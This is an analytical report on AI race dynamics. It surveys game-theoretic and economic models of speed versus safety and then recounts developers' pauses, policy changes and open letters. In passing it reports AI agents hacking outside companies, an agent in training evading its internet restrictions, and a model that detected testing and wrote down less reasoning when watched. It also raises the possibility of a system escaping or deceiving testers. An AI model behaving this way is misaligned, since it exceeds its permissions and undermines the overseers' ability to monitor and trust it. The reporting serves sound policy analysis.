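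When the danger is fully shared, his game is never a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the value of r. The earlier example can be one because its companies also compete for customers, so each loses when the other succeeds. Whether real companies face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends both on how dangerous the technology is and on how much each company loses when another succeeds.

Conitzer illustrates the shared danger with two tenants who both like candles and live in a house that may contain extremely flammable materials. If it does, a candle lit by either tenant will burn down the whole house. Someone living there alone would not take the risk, but a tenant whose neighbour lights candles every night would be no safer without their own.

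He finds it odd that anyone would end up in this situation, because not lighting candles is the default. His best explanation is habit. The tenants used to burn tiny candles that gave off little heat, and each still expects the other to light one now that the shops sell only large ones. AI companies have likewise grown used to one another pressing ahead with weaker systems. He thinks they should be able to coordinate now that the danger has changed, and suggests that defining a red line could turn a gradual drift into a clear decision.

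### More rivals and more information

Companies also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for any number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

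A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own.

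1. Suppose there are n teams, all equally careful, and one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
3. The team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. The gain equals the cost when s = μ/(en). If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

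The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero when μ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but cutting corners improves its chance of winning as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own ability and where everyone's ability is public. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

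| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Information is dangerous because it shows teams when they would gain by reducing safety. If abilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A team that did not know its rival was so close would have no reason to take that much risk. When teams know only their own abilities, the weak teams take the risks.

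Adding teams can lower the risk. When μ = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be a strong one that did not need to cut corners.

Less enmity also makes the race safer. With μ = 2 and five teams that know nobody's ability, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. Halving the number of teams would have the same effect, because the formula depends only on e multiplied by n. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and sometimes keeping teams' abilities secret, although secrecy makes trust harder to build. The case for secrecy doesn't extend to outside safety inspections, because the dangerous information in the model is about how capable the teams are. AI companies already publish much of that information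 in benchmark scores and product launches.

A newer model supports the point about the number of rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it. The firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, spreading the same resources over more firms shifts them towards speed and makes disaster more likely if any firm succeeds. By this reasoning, a new company founded to be more careful than the rest has to make up for the risk it adds by increasing competition.

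### Copying the winners

Managers may copy whichever competitor is doing best and never work out an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, to study a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

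In a short race for a very large prize, the outcome depends on two thresholds. If everyone is unsafe, they all finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. They would do better if everyone were safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

But imitation leads developers to behave safely only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe developer and half against another unsafe one. Adding the two cases together, the unsafe developer gets three times as much as the safe one.

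If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, yet carelessness spreads, so regulation helps. Above 78%, developers become careful without regulation, and below 33%, regulation does them more harm than good. In a very long race, what developers earn along the way matters more than the final prize, and careful developers usually do better. Han and colleagues even find that regulators should encourage risk-taking in some long races. Later work, summarised in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), found that punishing every unsafe developer regardless of circumstances can also hold back useful innovation in a short race.

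The lower threshold depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Their results hold when the developers share the setback, but if a disaster also harmed the public, caution would be better for society at risks well below 33%.

Evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them. Each player acted as a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The unsafe choice earned more money and moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a large prize but might then lose everything. The risk of that loss grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum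 of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses held. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to each other. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

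The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Losing players also had a simple reason to take risks in this game, because only players who won or tied could suffer the setback. A real AI disaster would also harm the companies that had lost the race.

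Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their analysis cannot show that one player's choice caused the next. Every pair was also competing, so the experiment does not show how much more safely people would have acted without a rival.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if rivalry disappeared, people would still have to decide how long to wait. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a society that can use an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. He concludes that it should keep using the AI until

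v = g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

Suppose the AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so that g/δ is 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v rises from 6 to 10. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 33%. On this assumption about welfare, society should accept that risk.

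Economists often assume instead that the benefits of wealth level off. In one standard version, welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so welfare is 6 now and can never exceed 7. The society should then stop using the AI after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use the AI at all on either assumption. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up".

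Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, the AI poses a single risk at the start. With the levelling-off assumption, the society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite wealth. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because people tire of extra years more slowly than they tire of extra money.

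Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite wealth, it falls to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. It rises to 91% if the death rate halves, because every later generation would also live longer.

Jones leaves out the possibility of making the AI safer first, and admits that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer reduce the risk. In a follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he calculates that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

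### When faster growth might be safer

Jones compares AI with a world in which standing still carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that existing technology may already be dangerous. They distinguish state risks from transition risks, a distinction Goff (2025) summarises. A state risk, such as the danger of nuclear war, lasts as long as society stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the invention is established.

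The chance that civilisation survives is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the yearly risks. If each year's risk depends only on the level of technology, society can reduce X by moving through the dangerous levels faster. For example, a stage with a yearly risk of 0.2% has a total risk of about 9.5% if it lasts 50 years and 4.9% if it lasts 25. Growth may also help because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Risk would then rise at first and later fall, and faster growth would bring the safer period sooner, though it might still increase the danger in the short run.

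Transition risks weaken the argument, because performing the same dangerous experiments earlier leaves the total risk unchanged. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that faster growth raises the risk if danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. For example, hurried researchers might have less time to learn from each result.

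In a made-up example of how the two effects combine, each doubling of speed halves the total risk from existing technology and doubles the total risk from new experiments. The overall risk is the sum of the two, in percentage points.

| Speed of progress | Existing technology | New experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 1.25 | 21.25 |
| Normal | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Double | 5 | 5 | 10 |
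| Four times | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

Here society is safest at double speed. If the two risks at normal speed were swapped, with 2.5 points from existing technology and 10 from experiments, society would be safest at half speed. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may easily be high.

This result supports AI companies less than it may appear to. The 2024 version concerns technology accelerating across all sectors, with protective technologies speeding up along with dangerous ones. A company that makes AI more capable faster than anyone learns to control it is accelerating only one sector. Also, people who think superintelligence is the greatest danger believe that transition risk is large and state risk comparatively small, as in the reversed example.

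### Bostrom's risky operation

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) when people alive today should want superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching it increases average life expectancy when

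(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

People could wait while researchers made the system safer, so they don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, a few of which appear below.

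| Yearly reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The reductions are relative, so a year of 10% progress lowers a risk of 50% to 45%. That is well worth the delay, even though people have about a one-in-40 chance of dying during each year of waiting. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year lowers it by only about two percentage points, which roughly matches the loss from waiting. The best policy in this model is then to launch, accepting a nearly one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

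Small changes in what people value can move the best launch date by decades. With a 50% initial risk and 1% yearly progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

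The best date also differs from person to person. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by the same formula someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and observes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch.

He expects safety research to speed up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study that system instead of weaker predecessors. He therefore often favours building the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before general use, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests during the pause could show whether to launch early or keep working. This policy would be dangerous if the system could escape or deceive its testers during the pause.

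The results depend most on counting only people alive now. If future generations count, extinction is far worse than a delay of some decades, and a long wait to reduce the risk looks much better. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration he sees in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of the paper, another critic expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view.

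### From the models to real companies

The timing models assume a single decision-maker, but real companies decide separately. Carl Shulman, another co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, made this objection to an earlier growth model by Aschenbrenner. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes him as saying that the model treats policy on extinction risk as one collective decision by the whole world. Bostrom's pause has the same problem. The leading company would have to wait just after building the most valuable system in history, when a close rival would give it the strongest reason to cut corners. The pause would probably have to be agreed in advance.

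The racing models include rivals but often leave out everyone else. Suppose the chance of disaster in the opening example is 5%. If both companies go ahead, each expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so both prefer racing to waiting and face no dilemma. But if the public would also lose 1,000 in a disaster, its expected loss is 50, far more than the 9 that the companies gain between them. Neither company wants an agreement to wait, so only somebody who represents the public would have a reason to stop them.

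No model can supply the chance of disaster, and the recommended strategy changes completely within the range that informed people consider plausible. The strategy also depends on how bad the disaster would be. If each company lost 1,000 instead of 100, the opening game would become a stag hunt at a risk of about 3% instead of 23%. A company that wanted to continue and a critic who wanted it to stop could therefore each choose numbers to support their position.

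Most of these games also reduce years of development to a single choice, whereas real companies can watch one another and respond. A company can announce a short delay, as Anthropic did in November 2026, and see whether others do the same before it risks a longer one. In the experiment, players were more likely to play safe after their opponents had done so, which suggests that restraint, like carelessness, may spread. But the players were strangers playing for small sums, with no investors and no engineers whom a rival might hire, so companies may behave differently.

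Even so, the games can be used to test whether a company's reasons are consistent. A company that thinks the danger is very low has a consistent case for racing, and its critics should dispute its estimate. If a company says the danger is high but that it must continue because its rivals will, it is describing a stag hunt, in which it would prefer to wait if it could be sure the others would wait too. Such a company has a strong reason to pay for inspections, accept them first and press its rivals to do the same, and outsiders can check whether it does.

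## What developers did when speed and safety conflicted

If competition is what keeps companies building, we would expect them to weaken their own safety rules when rivals draw close, delay a model only when forced to, and make larger sacrifices only if their rivals do too. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly had to choose between speed and safety since 2025, and most of their decisions fit this pattern. The main exceptions are a model that OpenAI shelved in September 2026 and a training run that Anthropic postponed two months later.

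### Changes to the rules

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to hold back any model that tests showed to be too dangerous until adequate safeguards were in place. Other leading companies then wrote similar policies. No American law required them, so each company could change its policy whenever it liked.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its policy so that it may relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and still err on the side of stronger safeguards. Even with those conditions, one careless company could lead OpenAI to lower its standards too.

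A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its safety levels, because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define the fourth level, including its warning signs, before reaching the third. It had not published the warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic did give Opus 4 the third-level protections, but it had dropped part of its planning for the next level.

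In February 2026 Anthropic made a much bigger change by removing its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. The company now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* compares a developer in this position to a pilot, perhaps a sincere one, who has an unsolved fault on the checklist, has just watched a rival take off, and can't be stopped by anyone outside the cockpit.

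One can defend both changes as honest, because a company that would break its pledge under pressure does not help the public by keeping it on paper. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, blames the companies for the pressure. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* quotes him as saying that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. By June, Anthropic was at least asking for joint action, though four months earlier it had still promised to stop alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company wanted developers to agree on a way to slow or stop together if AI began improving itself too fast for society to manage.

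### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra*, published in September, adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Rodriguez links the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and calls it an expensive decision of a kind AI companies almost never make. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and triggers an automatic pause if they cannot resolve the alert in time.

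On 3 September, six days after ending the hold, OpenAI began releasing Astra. By Rodriguez's account, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. OpenAI released it anyway and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The company did restrict Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that week. This limited a danger OpenAI could measure, but the company did not wait to resolve the doubt about Astra's aims.

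The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got round the restrictions on its internet access. Within days, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped other training and testing of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it halted GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

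Shelving a model weeks before its release costs more than pausing a training run, because the company has already paid for the model and cannot sell it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But it had released Astra less than a month earlier while that model's safety was in doubt, so OpenAI evidently did not treat every doubt as a reason to hold back a product.

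### Anthropic, Google, Meta and the White House accord

Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems. On 31 August the company announced that it had halted hacking evaluations run with outside partners and had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, for several weeks. The pause slowed work on future models without reducing service to existing customers. Fortune reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and had blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Some safety experts welcomed the changes at both companies but said more was needed.

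Google and Meta had similar incidents. According to KTVU's chronology, Meta's Muse model hacked another company in a misconfigured test, and Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed the Gemini attacks in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. That month Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Google kept releasing new models that autumn.

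Slowing down had wider support in principle. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed Amodei's September call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with it. The companies' backing did not commit them to slowing down by a specific date or amount.

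On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment to self-police. It has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no penalty. Signing it is weak evidence of restraint, particularly since Google, which kept up its releases, also signed.

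### How fast Anthropic is moving

Companies have been more willing to let outsiders examine their work than to slow down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September.

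Anthropic had separately invited METR to measure how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

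METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate uses a score that combines many benchmarks, and depends on which models METR counts and how it analyses them.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
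|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the score covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

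METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR calls this guess very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's pace. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiment to finish.

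METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it was not confident in this finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes the findings to suggest that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation. But even a doubled pace is far from AI that builds its successor alone, and METR's interviewees said people still drive the work.

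Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The cuts reveal little about Anthropic's motives, since a company could have made them solely for safety or solely to protect its lead. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

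METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

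The faster pace came partly from unreleased models, which a company can use to speed up its research while holding back its products. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, at least one around the time Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the first of the three scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

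### The measures of 30 November

At the end of November, Amodei announced measures that affect training and research as well as products. The Reuters article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes the main ones.

- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable.
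- The company postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then.
- It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and had also put off the full use of one frontier model inside the company.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the total does not indicate how many were serious. Scripps News adds that Anthropic is building new computing systems to protect its models from theft, and that Amodei called the delays in model launches "costly".

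The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require at first, with a government agency able to extend it. How much either would slow research depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, because researchers can go on using the old one while they wait. If research runs at speed u with the old model and v with the new one, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − u/v)

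days of progress at the new speed.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast as with the old model | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11.2 days | 72 days |

For small improvements, the 14-day rule hardly matters. It would matter more if each model could quickly build a much better successor and only the newest model were good enough to build the next. A 14-day wait would then limit a company to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four. Amodei defends the 14-day wait as an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen, and says it is enough to stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The rule also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which models advance the frontier and which research improves capability.

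### Restraint, gesture or self-interest

Amodei presents these decisions as restraint that costs the company money. Some of them clearly do, because a paused release brings in no revenue and an engineer working on security is not working on products. Rodriguez explains why a company that pauses alone is likely to fall further behind as AI does more of the research. If OpenAI paused for a month while AI was doing all of a rival's research, the rival could gain several months' worth of progress. This may already be starting, since METR estimates that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one month as it used to make in two.

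Häggström thinks the measures are far too small. He returns to his analogy of a driver in fog and now says that Amodei would slow the car from 90 km/h only to 85, not to 50. He supposes that nobody will be able to stop AI after six more generations of models, and calculates that six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days. He assumes that all progress stops during each wait, which is generous to Anthropic. If each generation made research twice as fast as the one before, the gain would be 42 days.

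Häggström's moral objection is stronger than his arithmetic. Amodei thinks waiting 60 to 90 days would be right, but does not adopt it without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He is among those who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

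Others suspect that leading companies want to keep new competitors out. The Executive Brief suggests that the biggest developers may use talk of a pause to shape regulation and competition before enforceable limits arrive. This is plausible, because a rule that slowed everyone equally would tend to preserve companies' current rankings, and Anthropic is near the top. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China, which would hold back foreign competitors.

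Amodei's other proposals don't fit this reading well. A company seeking protection would normally want one national law that overrides stricter state laws, and some immunity from lawsuits if it complies. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and as insisting that compliance should not shield companies from liability. Waiting periods for new frontier models would also fall first on the companies that build them. But these proposals are only requests, and a company can ask for a strict law it does not expect to pass.

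### Which decisions the race predicts

Competition explains the changes to the safety policies well. Both OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's removal of its pledge make a rival's behaviour a reason to take less care. Competition also explains why OpenAI released Astra while its testers were unsure, and why Google kept releasing models after its chief AI executive had supported a slowdown. The promise of embedded evaluators also fits this explanation, since it demanded little compared with a delay and OpenAI matched it almost at once.

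The waiting period gives an unusually exact measure of the same pressure. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but requires only 14 of his own company. Anthropic thinks safety calls for the additional 46 to 76 days, but it will not yet wait that long alone.

OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's paused training environments are harder to classify. Both followed attacks on outside companies, and even a developer that cared only about winning would want to regain control of its agents, avoid lawsuits and stop thieves from reaching its models. The size of OpenAI's September pause is more surprising if those were the only motives, but that pause also followed a breach.

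Competition does not explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just as Google was preparing new models, though fear of another public failure might. Anthropic's postponed training run is the clearest case of a developer slowing down despite competition. The company reported no incident that prompted the delay and had no promise that rivals would wait, and Google had just released its new models. But Anthropic had raised a record sum from investors only eleven days before the announcement, so it could absorb a six-week delay more easily than most companies. An extension in January would be stronger evidence that it will put safety before speed, especially if OpenAI or Google had released a better model by then.

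## Open letters and surveys on the pace of AI

AI companies set their own pace, but thousands of outsiders, and lately many of the companies' own employees, have signed public statements about it. In 2023 and 2025, the signers wanted developers to stop until they could continue safely. In 2026, employees of AI companies asked instead for the means to slow down if necessary. Surveys from the same years measure how many AI researchers and ordinary Americans share these worries, though the answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

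### From stopping to being able to slow down

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter's signers called on every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Musk, Tegmark, Conitzer, Häggström and three DeepMind researchers.

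Under the letter's proposal, developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and nobody knew how to meet it for a large neural network. A footnote supports it with a much milder international principle, that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) concedes that the letter's wider reforms would take longer than six months. The letter put the burden of proof on developers but left open what would happen if six months passed and nobody had met the standard.

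A month before FLI's letter, OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and an agreement to limit the growth of their computing power. FLI quoted this in the letter and added, "That point is now." No leading company paused. Two months after the letter, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recalls, Altman and senior people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not commit them to slowing down.

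FLI's next major statement came on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signers want to ban work on superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates.

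Signers of the call for a prohibition did not all describe it the same way. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signer, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Meeting that standard would require a guarantee, whereas scientists might reach a consensus based on assurance short of a guarantee.

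The 2025 condition is stricter than the 2023 one because it has no time limit, but it covers less. A company could keep training frontier models as long as nobody counted them as superintelligence.

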